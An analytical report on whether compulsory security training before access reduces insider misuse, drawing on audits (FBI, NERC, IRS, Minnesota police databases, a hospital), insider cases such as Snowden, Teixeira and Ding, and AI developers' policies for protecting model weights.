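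The government's March 2026 fact sheet gave a compliance rate of 98.9% for US person queries, but this rate covered only searches the FBI had labelled as such. In April the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that had sued for FBI records, said some of the redacted documents it received showed continuing negligence in searches. The documents show that violations persisted, but not how common they were.

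Training could have done little to prevent unapproved use of the original filter. The FBI did not treat using the filter as a search until the DOJ's lawyers examined it, so even an employee who knew the rules perfectly would have had no reason to ask for approval.

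## What audits find about training records and access

The lawyers who check the FBI's searches look at what trained people did with their access, but most audits of a training gate only check whether everyone with access had completed the course in time. Such an audit can show that an organisation followed its own rule, but not that the rule reduced misuse, because an employee who completed all the training on time can still misuse their access to look up a neighbour.

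### How auditors test a training gate

An auditor typically picks a sample from a list of active accounts or door passes. For each person, the auditor compares the date access began with the date the person completed the course. If access began first, the organisation did not enforce the training requirement. If the latest course is older than the rule allows, the organisation should have retrained the person or suspended their access.

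The sample has to come from the list of accounts. Everyone in the training records has taken the course, so an auditor who sampled those records would never find the people who had slipped past the gate. Small samples also miss small leaks. If 3% of users have access without training, a random sample of 25 accounts will contain none of them about 47% of the time:

0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.47

With a sample of 100 accounts, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 5%.

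### The rule for the electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the security standards for companies that run the continent's main power grid. NERC's *CIP-004-7* requires these companies to have people complete training "prior to granting" them login access to important control systems or unescorted access to the rooms that house those systems. People with either kind of access must repeat the training at least once every 15 calendar months. The successor version, *CIP-004-8*, keeps both requirements.

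The rule requiring training before access has an exception for "CIP Exceptional Circumstances", which are emergencies such as natural disasters. After a storm, for example, a company could let an untrained repair crew into a control room. NERC's examples of evidence for auditors include a record of when the company invoked the exception.

The training covers nine topics, including security policies, visitors, handling sensitive information, and how to recognise and respond to an incident. Most of this helps people do their jobs correctly, and no topic is specifically about deliberate misuse by insiders. Other parts of the standard are more relevant to such misuse. They require companies to check criminal records going back seven years, confirm every quarter that everyone with access has an authorisation on file, and remove a person's remote access and unescorted entry within 24 hours of their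 employment ending.

### Penalties for untrained access

Regional bodies enforce the standard, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can review the penalties. The law firm White & Case has summarised many of the early cases in its *NERC Case Notes*. The table shows four from 2011 and 2012 in which people had access before completing the required training.

| Who had access | For how long | Use of the access | Penalty |
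|---|---|---|---|
| A new security officer | About a week | Entered a secure area unescorted 18 times | $180,000, including other violations |
| Nine people | About six weeks | Three entered a secure area, but none used the critical equipment | $20,000 for eight violations |
| One employee out of 332 | Not given | Did not reach or try to reach the critical equipment | $12,600 for nine violations |
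| One person | Several days | None | $7,000 |

The enforcement bodies found no actual harm in any of the four cases. Each time, they were reassured by other safeguards or by the fact that people had not used their access, and they did not explain what the missing training would have prevented. In the last case, the person did not know he could enter the secure area. According to White & Case, he had no account on the equipment inside, and guards and cameras watched the area around the clock.

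The lack of harm is weak evidence that training is unnecessary, because nine people over six weeks add up to only about one person-year of access. If one in a hundred untrained workers misused their access each year (a hypothetical rate), the chance of any misuse in this group would be only about 1%.

In some violations, the people involved may have been trained. One company found that it could not show that 32.2% of the affected employees had completed their training on time. The regional body treated this mainly as a documentation problem, and the company paid $51,000 for this and four other violations. An auditor who finds a gap in the records cannot tell whether the employee missed the course or the company lost the certificate.

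The first version of the grid rule gave companies 90 days after granting access to train people, and White & Case describe a company that missed that deadline for fifteen employees. The rule later required training before access. Comparing misuse under the two versions would be useful, but the penalty cases don't allow it because they record breaches of the training rule, not what trained and untrained people did with their access.

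### How much a leak matters

A small leak in a training gate does little to weaken the effect of the training. Suppose that training cuts each person's misuse by 20% and that 3% of users slip past the gate (both figures are invented). If those users are otherwise like their colleagues, total misuse falls by:

20% × 97% = 19.4%

Closing the leak completely would gain only another 0.6 percentage points. If training has no effect on deliberate misuse, closing the leak would not help prevent theft.

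People who get access without the training may be riskier than average, but this makes only a moderate difference. If each of them committed five times as many violations as a colleague would without training, the overall reduction in violations would still be about 17%.

A leak is worrying mainly because it suggests that the organisation doesn't control who has access. White & Case describes a security officer who accidentally gave key-card access to a contractor who had completed neither the required training nor the background check. The company noticed in one of its fortnightly audits and removed the access within three days.

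A 2012 settlement covered a minor training lapse along with serious violations. Three companies had given a manager access to restricted areas before he finished his physical security training. The regional body considered the risk minimal because he had passed a background check and never tried to enter. But the settlement covered 73 violations in all and cost the companies $725,000. They had divided responsibility for compliance among six executives and did not know their own security procedures well. NERC judged that the violations together posed a serious or substantial risk to the grid, according to White & Case.

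### Completion rates at the tax agency

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a much larger gap than the grid companies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the IRS's training records for fiscal year 2021 in *Security of Taxpayer Information* (2023). IRS employees met the agency's goal of 97% completion for courses on protecting taxpayer information. Contractors had no such goal, and fewer than 75% completed their training. Of the roughly 14,000 contractors assigned a course on insider threats, about 4,800 (34%) did not finish it.

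With the same hypothetical 20% effect, a 66% completion rate would reduce misuse by 13.2%. This shortfall in completion matters more than one of 3%, but only if the course works. GAO concluded that contractors were at greater risk of being unprepared to handle taxpayer information, but did not show that they misused it more often than employees did.

Several IRS offices oversaw contractors, but none had an overall view of contractors' unauthorised access to tax records. When the agency monitored cases among its own employees, it did not account for how many were authorised to see the records. It therefore could not calculate a rate of misuse or tell whether an office had many cases because its employees misused their access more often or because more of them had access.

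In September 2023 the IRS set a goal for 90% of its contractors to complete the training course. It had 14,000 contractors, so it could meet the goal while 1,400 kept working without the course. The agency later analysed its misuse cases from the 2023 fiscal year, found no trends and took no further action. It would have learned more by comparing the rates of misuse cases among contractors who had and had not finished the course, though conscientious contractors are probably more likely to finish, which would skew the comparison.

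The agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), has recommended a stricter approach for a different course. Cameron (2023) reported in *Over 25% Of IRS Contractors Didn't Complete Security Prep* that more than a quarter of contractors working in IRS buildings missed a compulsory security briefing between July 2021 and June 2022. After the deadline alone had failed to ensure completion, TIGTA's *Assessment of the Internal Revenue Service’s Active Shooter Readiness and Training* recommended refusing entry to contractors who did not complete the briefing on time. The briefing included advice on surviving a shooting, so the case provides no evidence about insider misuse.

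Threatening to remove access may not produce compliance either. IRS staff and contractors with significant security duties had to take eight hours of specialised training a year or face sanctions and lose access. But an older TIGTA audit found that most people at the agency's cyber incident response centre had not taken the required courses, FedScoop reported. The IRS had counted ten people who completed the training in 2015 and seven in 2016, but TIGTA disputed those figures because several of the people counted had not done enough hours.

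Newer audits have found gaps in the records needed to detect misuse. TIGTA (2026) reviewed more than 18,000 sites on a platform IRS staff use to share documents and found that 52% had no audit logs. If someone opened a file on one of those sites out of curiosity, the agency might have no record of it, even if its training records were complete.

TIGTA also visited two contractor sites where workers handle and scan paper tax records. According to FedScoop's *Watchdog flags security issues with IRS’s Zero Paper Initiative*, TIGTA found that 14 workers without IRS authorisation to see taxpayer information had been in the areas containing it 1,375 times, an average of almost 100 times each. At one site, a loading dock stood open during the day. Training would not have kept these workers out, because the missing control was authorisation.

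### The Treasury payment systems

In 2025 a federal court made training a condition of access to the US Treasury's systems for making government payments. The Treasury had given access to members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration initiative to cut spending, and a group of states led by New York sued.

In *New York v. Trump*, Judge Jeannette Vargas blocked the team's access in February 2025. She ordered the Treasury to report on the team's training and vetting. In April she allowed one member to use the systems once he completed the training normally required of Treasury staff with similar access and filed a financial disclosure.

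The April order in effect made training a condition of access for one person. Vargas was ruling on whether the Treasury had followed a lawful and reasoned process for granting access. The case shows that a court may treat training as part of responsible access management, but it provides no evidence on how well the training prevents misuse.

### Misuse by police in Minnesota

In *Law Enforcement’s Use of State Databases* (2013), the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor examined police searches of two databases as well as the training of those with access. One database held the photographs and personal details of everyone with a state driver's licence or identity card. The other, CIBRS, held incident reports that police agencies shared with one another.

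More than 11,000 police staff used Minnesota's driver's licence website in the 2012 fiscal year, and state investigations found that 88 of them had misused it. More than half of all users also made searches that auditors considered questionable, such as looking up people with their own surname or searching disproportionately for one sex. The auditors had not determined whether these searches were misuse (Minnesota Legislative Audit Commission minutes, 2013). Some of the surname searches may have been legitimate, since an officer with a common surname such as Johnson is likely to meet others who share it.

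Minnesota required civilian police staff to take training before they used the website but exempted sworn officers, according to CBS News' *Auditor Says Minn. Police's Data Use Has Problems*. Comparing rates of misuse between the trained staff and the exempt officers would have been useful, although the two groups also do different work and have different reasons to search.

State law set a stricter rule for CIBRS. Only certified users could search it, so police agencies had to make sure their staff took a course on proper use and passed a test. Only 62 people searched the database that year, and 12 of them did so for purposes the law forbade, such as checks on people applying for gun permits. All 12 were doing police work, so they had either misunderstood the law or ignored it to get a job done.

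The database with compulsory training had a misuse rate of 19%, compared with 0.8% for the website, where most users probably did not have to be trained. This difference does not show that training increased misuse, because the 0.8% counts only people whom the state had investigated and found to have misused the website, and the state did little monitoring to find others. The law also allowed police to use licence data for many purposes but CIBRS for only six, which made it easier to break the CIBRS rules by accident.

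We also cannot assume that all 12 had completed the training, because some agencies had recorded test results inaccurately and people who had not finished their certification could use CIBRS. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor recommended closing this gap and having the course describe the forbidden searches that auditors kept finding, as well as the permitted ones. That advice fits the experiments on honesty oaths, in which promises that named the forbidden act tended to work better than general ones.

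A warning seems to have changed behaviour more quickly. Searches on the website dropped sharply in August 2011, when the state warned police agencies about misuse of the licence data. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Audit finds common misuse of Minnesota driver data* (2013) reports that the auditors thought users might have stopped misusing the data, become reluctant to make even lawful searches, or both. The warning coincided with publicity about a former police officer whose colleagues had allegedly looked her up many times, so fear of being caught may have mattered more than new knowledge of the rules.

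Routine checks missed one of the worst cases. An employee of the state's natural resources department made about 19,000 searches over nearly five years, almost all for women. The state reviewed its 50 heaviest users each month, but he spread his searches out and never appeared among them. Investigators found him only after someone left a note on a colleague's car. He averaged about 320 searches a month, so he would also have stayed below the 500 that the legislative auditors treated as very suspicious. Their other test, which flagged users who made at least 70% of their searches for people of one sex, would have caught him.

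### A new gate without a measured result

Minnesota then made training a condition of access to driver's licence data. By April 2014, police staff had to complete training and certification before using a new search application, and renew both every two years. They could use the application only from dedicated computers on a secure network, and had to give a reason for viewing a photograph. The state also began random audits and acquired software to look for unusual patterns of use. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor listed these improvements in its follow-up but did not report whether misuse had fallen.

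Later figures do not show whether training reduced misuse. The Austin Daily Herald's *Minn. audit finds half of cops did questionable searches* (2016) reports that the state disclosed only a handful of cases in which it or local agencies had disciplined police employees for misusing databases from 2013 to 2015. These are not comparable to the 88 cases from a single year, because those counted people found to have misused the data, including many who received only a letter. Even if misuse did fall, the new monitoring or the secure network could have been the cause.

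A case in California gives more reason to think that training can remedy misunderstandings. Police there share a network, CLETS, that gives access to criminal histories and vehicle records. According to MiraCosta College's *CLETS/NCIC Initial Training for Less Than Full and Full Access Operators*, new users must be trained within six months of starting work, and the training must cover the consequences of misuse.

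California police agencies reported more than 7,000 violations involving state databases in 2023, and the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department was responsible for 6,789 of them, according to Criminal Legal News' *California Police Misused State Databases Over 7,000 Times in 2023*. Reason reported that the sheriff's staff had broken a specific rule against using the network to check people who wanted to carry concealed guns. Police in Minnesota had misused CIBRS for a similar purpose. The department retrained the unit responsible, and according to the notes of a later meeting, nobody had identified further misuse.

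Training should solve this kind of problem, because a whole unit was apparently making the same mistake in its normal work. But the department also introduced new procedures, and the absence of identified violations means little unless someone kept checking the searches. Retraining a unit about a mistake it has just made is also much easier than preventing unknown future misuse with a general course.

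### Training after the Yakima snooping

Regulators also order training after staff open records out of curiosity. The US health department, HHS (2023), announced that 23 emergency department security guards at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state had used their own logins to open the records of 419 patients without a work reason. The hospital reported the breach in February 2018 and settled in May 2023 without admitting liability. It paid $240,000 and agreed to two years of monitoring.

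The settlement required the hospital to expand its existing training programme. Staff with access to patient information had to take the new training and repeat it at least every 12 months. They had to attest to the privacy policies before getting access, but they did not have to take the training first. New employees had to take it within 30 days of starting.

Under the same settlement, the hospital had to send HHS its training materials and signed statements that all staff had completed the initial course. It also had to investigate any violation of the privacy rules that it learned of, and report the serious ones. HHS could therefore check whether staff had taken the course and how many serious violations the hospital had noticed. But the hospital did not have to report a rate of improper access or a comparison with the period before the new training.

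Experts who commented on the case disagreed about what to address first. David Sims, who runs a cybersecurity company, told The Hospitalist that training was essential because employees may assume they are allowed to open anything the system shows them. Paul Redding, from a company that sells privacy compliance software, asked why security guards could see medical records at all. The government's investigation indicated that the guards did not need this access for their jobs, according to Thomson Reuters' *HHS Investigation of Snooping Security Guards Results in $240,000 Settlement*.

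Restricting access is the more reliable remedy, as Redding's question suggests. The settlement also required the hospital to limit access to people who had been granted the right to it. If the hospital had applied least privilege and given the guards no access to medical records, they could not have opened any with their logins, whether or not they had taken a course. An auditor could also verify the restriction directly by checking whether any guard's account still opens patient records.

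## What individual insider cases show

Audits count missing certificates and improper searches but seldom describe the people responsible. Investigations of well-known leaks and thefts do, and some record what the insider had learned in training. The four cases below are Edward Snowden's and Jack Teixeira's leaks of US government secrets, Linwei Ding's theft of trade secrets from Google, and the alleged bugging of a conference room at OpenAI. In each case it helps to know whether the employer had trained the person, whether they knew they were breaking the rules, what made the act possible and what exposed it.

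### Edward Snowden

In 2013 Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, gave journalists classified documents about US surveillance. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) reported that he removed about 1.5 million documents. The committee was hostile to him, but its review describes his training in unusual detail.

NSA staff had to take an online course on Section 702, the same surveillance law that governs the FBI's searches, and pass a test based on realistic scenarios at the end. Anyone who failed had to repeat the course, and after three failures had to attend a class in person. According to the committee, Snowden failed. In June 2012 he visited a training officer at NSA headquarters, upset and convinced the course was rigged. The officer told him he could try again and that all the answers were in the course material.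 On 12 July he began downloading classified documents in bulk.

This looks like a training requirement that was not enforced, but enforcing it would probably have changed little. The course taught staff how to handle one kind of surveillance data lawfully. Snowden did not need it to know that he could not take secret documents home. He contacted a journalist under a false name and told his supervisor that he needed medical leave before flying to Hong Kong.

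In September 2012 Snowden applied for a job in the NSA's hacking unit and passed the entrance test after finding it and its answers among the files he had taken. He also read training material closely while he was breaking the rules. In April 2013, after removing documents many times, he emailed the agency's lawyers about a different compulsory course because he thought it wrongly gave presidential orders the same rank as statutes. A lawyer confirmed that an order cannot override a statute.

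Critics dispute how much the failed test proves. The Intercept (2016), co-founded by two of the journalists Snowden had contacted, pointed out that the committee did not identify what he got wrong. The blog emptywheel (2016) argued that because the committee's unnamed source had also described a software problem, the source could not have been the training officer and had no first-hand knowledge. The committee acknowledged that it had not interviewed Snowden's co-workers or supervisors and had relied on officials who had read reports of such interviews.

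These objections weaken details such as Snowden's mood during the visit. The failure itself is better supported, because the committee also cited an NSA document about the course's content and "trick questions". emptywheel raised the possibility that any gap in Snowden's knowledge of the privacy rules reflected badly on the NSA's training, but one person's result is not enough to show whether the training was at fault.

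Snowden's job as a systems administrator gave him most of what he needed. He could use bulk downloading tools and search his colleagues' network drives. Moving large numbers of files was part of his work, so the copying set off no alerts. The committee found that he also misled several co-workers into giving him their security credentials, and one of them later lost their clearance and resigned. Ordinary training might have helped the co-workers he deceived.

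In 2012 another administrator noticed that Snowden's drive was unusually full and asked what he was doing. Snowden gave an answer that fitted his job. His employer, Booz Allen Hamilton, started looking for him only when he failed to return from leave in June 2013. It reported him to the NSA on the day the first article appeared, and four days later he named himself as the source.

### Jack Teixeira

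Teixeira is a clearer example of a trained person who broke rules he knew. He maintained classified workstations for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard and received a top-secret clearance in 2021. From about January 2022, he shared secrets on Discord by typing them out and posting images of documents. He pleaded guilty in March 2024 and later received a 15-year sentence.

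The Justice Department's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* states that the guardsman leaked classified documents despite "his considerable training". His superiors had also warned him twice, once to stop taking notes on classified intelligence and once to stop his "deep dives" into it. Nearly all the documents in the images he posted bore markings such as "SECRET" or "TOP SECRET", so he had a reminder of their classification almost every time.

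A single email almost ended repeat snooping in the hospital trial, but two in-person warnings did not stop Teixeira. His motive may be one reason. Prosecutors said he wanted to impress friends online, who would have lost interest if he had stopped. Another is that he kept his access after each warning. In the terms of deterrence theory, he may have concluded from the warnings that detection was likely but punishment was not.

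His access made the leaks easy. His job was to repair other people's workstations, but he could also run hundreds of searches for intelligence unrelated to that work and carry documents out of the secure building.

People in Teixeira's unit knew that he was seeking out intelligence and failed to act properly, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported, but the Air Force's inspector general found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was leaking it. According to WBUR (2023), the inspector general concluded that several officials had intentionally failed to take the required action. The Air Force disciplined 15 people and removed some from command.

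Teixeira seems to have been caught because the documents he leaked spread beyond the chatroom. They reached other social media and eventually pro-Russian military bloggers, according to GBH (2024). He had been leaking for more than a year when federal agents arrested him in April 2023.

After the sentencing, acting US attorney Joshua Levy said he expected trainers to start using Teixeira's name the next day, Good Morning America reported. A real 15-year sentence makes a course's warnings about punishment more believable. But staff who hear the whole story will also learn how long he kept leaking after his superiors became suspicious.

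### Linwei Ding

Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the infrastructure of its AI data centres. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded them to his own computer. The files contained trade secrets about how to train large models, not model weights. They described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer.

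A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

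Accounts of the trial focus more on what Ding hid than on what Google had taught him. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about his roles at two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. While he was in China promoting that company, he had an intern scan his Google badge so he would appear to be at the office. "He knew very well what he was doing," Chhabria said at the sentencing. Ding would have learned nothing new from another course explaining the rule.

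Ding does not seem to have needed much skill. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, the uploads went on for almost a year, and Google was alerted too late to keep the files inside the company. Blocking transfers to personal accounts would have been more useful here than training about them.

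The sentence is also a problem for a training course that relies on deterrence. Chhabria went above the standard range of zero to six months because he thought that range was too lenient for what Ding had done. But an engineer who doubts that anyone will notice, and who weighs even the higher sentence against the chance to run a company, may not fear it much.

### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal agents arrested an engineer who worked at OpenAI. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, prosecutors allege that the engineer hid an audio recorder in toilet paper in a conference room used by executives. A court filing also alleges that the engineer used an AI tool meant for staff to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. The engineer was allegedly in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was recruiting for a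 new AI company.

The engineer pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November 2026. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot (2026).

If the engineer hid a microphone in toilet paper, as alleged, they must have known that the act was forbidden. The allegations include nothing about the engineer's training. A training requirement for access to model weights would not have applied anyway, because planting the device required only permission to enter the building. OpenAI itself found the recorder.

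Access rules could limit misuse like the alleged searches for executives' travel plans, though not the use of a microphone. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its main repository does not contain model weights. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers see the case as a reason for tighter limits on what employees can access.

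### Why cases cannot measure the effect of training

These cases cover only misuse that somebody discovered. An employee who considered copying a file, remembered their security training and decided against it does not appear in any investigation. So even if training were very effective, the recorded cases would still include trained employees who misused their access.

Suppose that 95% of the people with access have taken a course. If the course has no effect on theft, about 95% of thieves will have taken it. If it halves each person's risk of stealing, the share of thieves who have taken it is still:

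(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 90%

Distinguishing 90% from 95% with reasonable confidence would take more than 200 cases with reliable training records, and the people who skipped the course would have to be otherwise similar to those who took it. If the training requirement is strictly enforced, the comparison is impossible because everyone with access, including every thief, has taken the course.

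Known cases also overrepresent insiders who wanted other people to see what they had. Snowden gave his documents to the press and Teixeira posted his for an audience, so both leaks were likely to surface eventually. Someone who sells one file to one buyer might never be caught.

The cases do support the narrower conclusion that training was not enough. Teixeira's provides the strongest evidence because he had been trained and personally warned twice, and the documents were marked as classified. Snowden's is weaker because the course he failed was about something else. Ding's shows that knowing the rule was not enough, whatever Google's courses had contained. Supporters of requiring training before access could fairly reply that nobody expects a course to stop everyone, but an organisation that a single theft could ruin needs other safeguards as well.

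### Larger collections of cases

Conclusions drawn from a larger collection of cases are less likely to be skewed by one unusual person. The best-known collection is held by the CERT insider threat centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which groups deliberate cases into fraud, theft of intellectual property and sabotage, and treats accidents separately. These categories are useful because security training could plausibly prevent many accidents but few frauds.

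The share of cases in each category is harder to interpret. Fraud causes a financial loss, which gives the employer a reason to go to court. A misdirected email rarely leads to a prosecution, and a company may deal with a theft privately to protect its reputation. A collection built from public records will therefore underrepresent accidents.

Deliberate misuse takes varied forms in the well-known cases that Pistillo and colleagues cite. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, sent classified reports to online outlets. Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, denied the city administrative control over part of its own network. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed counterintelligence secrets to a foreign state and hid it for decades. For most of that time, no collection of cases would have included him, and the FBI would have counted him among the staff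 who followed the rules.

### Training colleagues to notice and report

In three of the four cases, someone close to the insider could have refused to help or raised the alarm. Snowden's co-workers gave him their credentials, an intern scanned Ding's badge, and Teixeira's superiors knew about his searches. Training colleagues and superiors could work even if every would-be thief ignored the course. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes such training.

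What security training should teach depends on what went wrong. A simple rule, such as never lending a credential or scanning a badge for anyone, could have helped Snowden's co-workers and Ding's intern. In Teixeira's unit, according to the inspector general, several officials deliberately failed to act. Another lesson on warning signs would not have helped them much, but an easier way to report, or the knowledge that silence would be punished, might have.

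There is little direct evidence that such training works. The closest experiment is the phishing trial at the financial technology firm, where training did not significantly increase reporting. Reporting a colleague is also harder than reporting a stranger's email, because it can end a friendship or damage someone's career. The note that exposed the Minnesota state employee shows that a tip can be valuable, but not whether training makes tips more likely.

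More reports would also mean more false alarms. In an invented example, a company has 5,000 employees, two of whom are planning a theft, and trained colleagues report half of the would-be thieves and 1% of everyone else. They would report one would-be thief and about 50 innocent people, so about 2% of the reports would be correct.

A security team therefore needs a quick and discreet way to check each report, which usually means good logs. The administrator who asked about Snowden's full drive had noticed a real warning sign but received a plausible answer. Someone able to compare the files on the drive with Snowden's assigned work might not have accepted that answer.

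## What AI developers require of staff with access to model weights

RAND, the industry body Frontier Model Forum and the AI developer Anthropic have recommended or required security training for people who work on frontier models. In their documents, access to model weights depends on a person's job, a colleague's approval and the security of the person's computer. None of the three states outright that staff must finish a course before getting access.

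### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 report in which RAND counted leaked models also set out five security levels for protecting weights. RAND drew on interviews with about 30 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop and lists the minimum measures to add to those of the levels below. RAND offered the levels as benchmarks, not a formal standard.

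| Level | Attackers it should stop | Training it adds | Other measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A basic security course for new staff | Access only for relevant groups of staff, with a log |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Compulsory periodic training for everyone | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Recognising approaches by outsiders, reporting suspicions, awareness of monitoring | Repeated screening, limits on numbers, interfaces that resist copying |
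| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | None in RAND's overview | Occasional tests of employees' integrity, hardware limits on data leaving the system |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | None in RAND's overview | Supervised access for everyone, a completely isolated network |

At SL2, the compulsory course covers deception by outsiders, passwords, untrusted USB devices and how to report suspicious activity. People whose work affects the security of the weights also learn about system configuration errors, though RAND does not specify that they must do so before starting that work. The security team sends fake phishing emails to find and educate staff who break the rules, a method that had small effects at best in most of the randomised trials.

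These training requirements address mistakes. RAND does not include insiders among the threats that SL2 is meant to stop, but it warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer could therefore train every employee, meet SL2 and still have little protection against an engineer who decides to steal the weights.

SL3 is the first level that deals with deliberate theft by staff, so employees learn in training that the company monitors contact with the weights, which RAND intends as a deterrent. They also learn how to tell if someone is trying to recruit them and what happens to people who tamper with sensitive files. RAND says that having employees sign a statement about these consequences appears to increase compliance. The experiments on honesty pledges somewhat support this, but their average effects were small and the temptations trivial.

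SL3 also includes training in reporting colleagues. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This suggests that there is often something to report, but people may remember ordinary behaviour as worrying once a colleague has been arrested. The figure also leaves out thieves who were never caught and employees who behaved the same way but stole nothing.

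Training does not appear again in the overviews of SL4 and SL5. Against the most capable attackers, RAND relies on isolating the weights and supervising the people who work with them. It judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5.

SL4 could lead a developer to require training before access to weights, because it calls for compliance with the strictest tier of FedRAMP, which includes NIST's control AT-3. That control requires people in certain roles to train before they get access, so it would apply to weights only if the developer counted the engineers who handle them among those roles.

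### Conditions for computers

RAND does make access conditional in other ways. At SL2, a device must have monitoring software before it can connect to the internal network, and it loses access if its security updates are overdue. Personal devices must install them within seven days. SL3 shortens the deadline to two days for critical updates and extends the checks to everything on the network, including printers and thermostats.

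These rules work much like a training gate, with a requirement, a deadline and a suspension. RAND did not write the same rule for people who are late with their course, although the FBI has one for staff who search its surveillance data.

The reason may be RAND's principle, set out at SL3, that software should enforce security policies wherever feasible so that they do not depend on people following instructions. RAND gives the example of millions of emails that were meant for the US military (".mil") but were sent to addresses in Mali (".ml"). A filter can stop such a message, whereas a course can only remind staff to check the address. By the same reasoning, an interface that prevents staff from exporting the weights is better than training that tells them not to.

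### How many people should have access

RAND's most specific proposals on staff limit how many people have access to the weights. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. The total is at most 170 people, or fewer if the groups overlap. Nobody would keep access permanently, and anyone with access would go through extensive screening every six months.

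The limit on output shows how such a system could restrain someone whom training had not. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might be allowed to take out one gigabyte a month. For a model of one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, copying everything would take:

1,000 ÷ 1 = 1,000 months, or about 83 years

RAND advises assuming that a useful copy is at most a tenth the size of the full file, because a compressed copy can still perform well and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. One person would then need about eight years to take a useful copy, but 50 people who pooled their allowances could do it in two months. Their combined total therefore also needs a limit, and RAND gives the example of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.

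Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is in the low tens. Others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary, impractical or not worth the harm to research. RAND responded that copy-resistant interfaces reduce the trade-off between security and research, although many existing tools for debugging models and studying how they work require full access to the weights.

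The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's security levels to recommend how much security different dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic's 2026 policy also refers to one of these levels, SL4. A developer that adopts a level in full commits to the training it lists, but the level doesn't explicitly require staff to complete that training before they get access.

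### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum represents leading AI developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It based its recommendations on documents its members have published and on discussions with their security experts. The recommendations are therefore some evidence of what these companies consider normal, though the Forum notes that they may not suit every firm.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on basic security practices recommends training employees about insider threats to make colleagues more accountable to one another. Like the extension of AT-2 in NIST's catalogue, this training is for the people who might notice a theft. The brief lists it last among its measures against insiders, after least privilege, up-to-date records of who has access, behaviour monitoring and the labelling of sensitive information.

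The brief also recommends that two or more privileged administrators cooperate on security-critical tasks. This could stop a careless or malicious administrator if the second person checks the request. Such a rule can fail when staff share credentials, as Snowden's co-workers did with him. Training in why the second approval matters could help, but the Forum does not make it a condition for becoming an approver.

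### Anthropic's two kinds of insider

Anthropic has published more detail about insiders than the Forum has. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, described two security standards. The lower one, ASL-2, required periodic security training for all employees, on subjects such as strong passwords and correct system configuration. It also required an insider risk programme that tied access to job roles. However, the policy did not make training a condition of access.

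The higher standard, ASL-3, aimed to protect weights from most attackers. Anthropic first applied it in the same month, when it released the model Claude Opus 4, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. The standard covered "internal employees", but a footnote divided insiders into two kinds:

- "Basic" insider risk came from people without access to the systems that process model weights.
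- "Sophisticated" insider risk came from people who had lasting access to those systems or could request it for a limited time.

ASL-3 covered only basic insiders. Insiders counted as sophisticated if they could request access to the weights and as basic otherwise, regardless of their skill. The standard therefore left out the same people to whom a training requirement for access to weights would apply.

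Anthropic introduced this exclusion on 14 May 2025. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic said the main danger at that level of capability came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards to make weapons. It thought they were more likely to get around the safeguards by jailbreaking the model than by stealing the weights. It also argued that relatively few employees were capable of theft, so they added little to the risk.

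It is reasonable to argue that a leak is less likely when few people have access, but that does not make a leak less harmful. One employee who published the weights could give many people an unguarded model at once, and Anthropic could not take it back. RAND also set different priorities and made reducing the risk from insiders a key goal of SL3.

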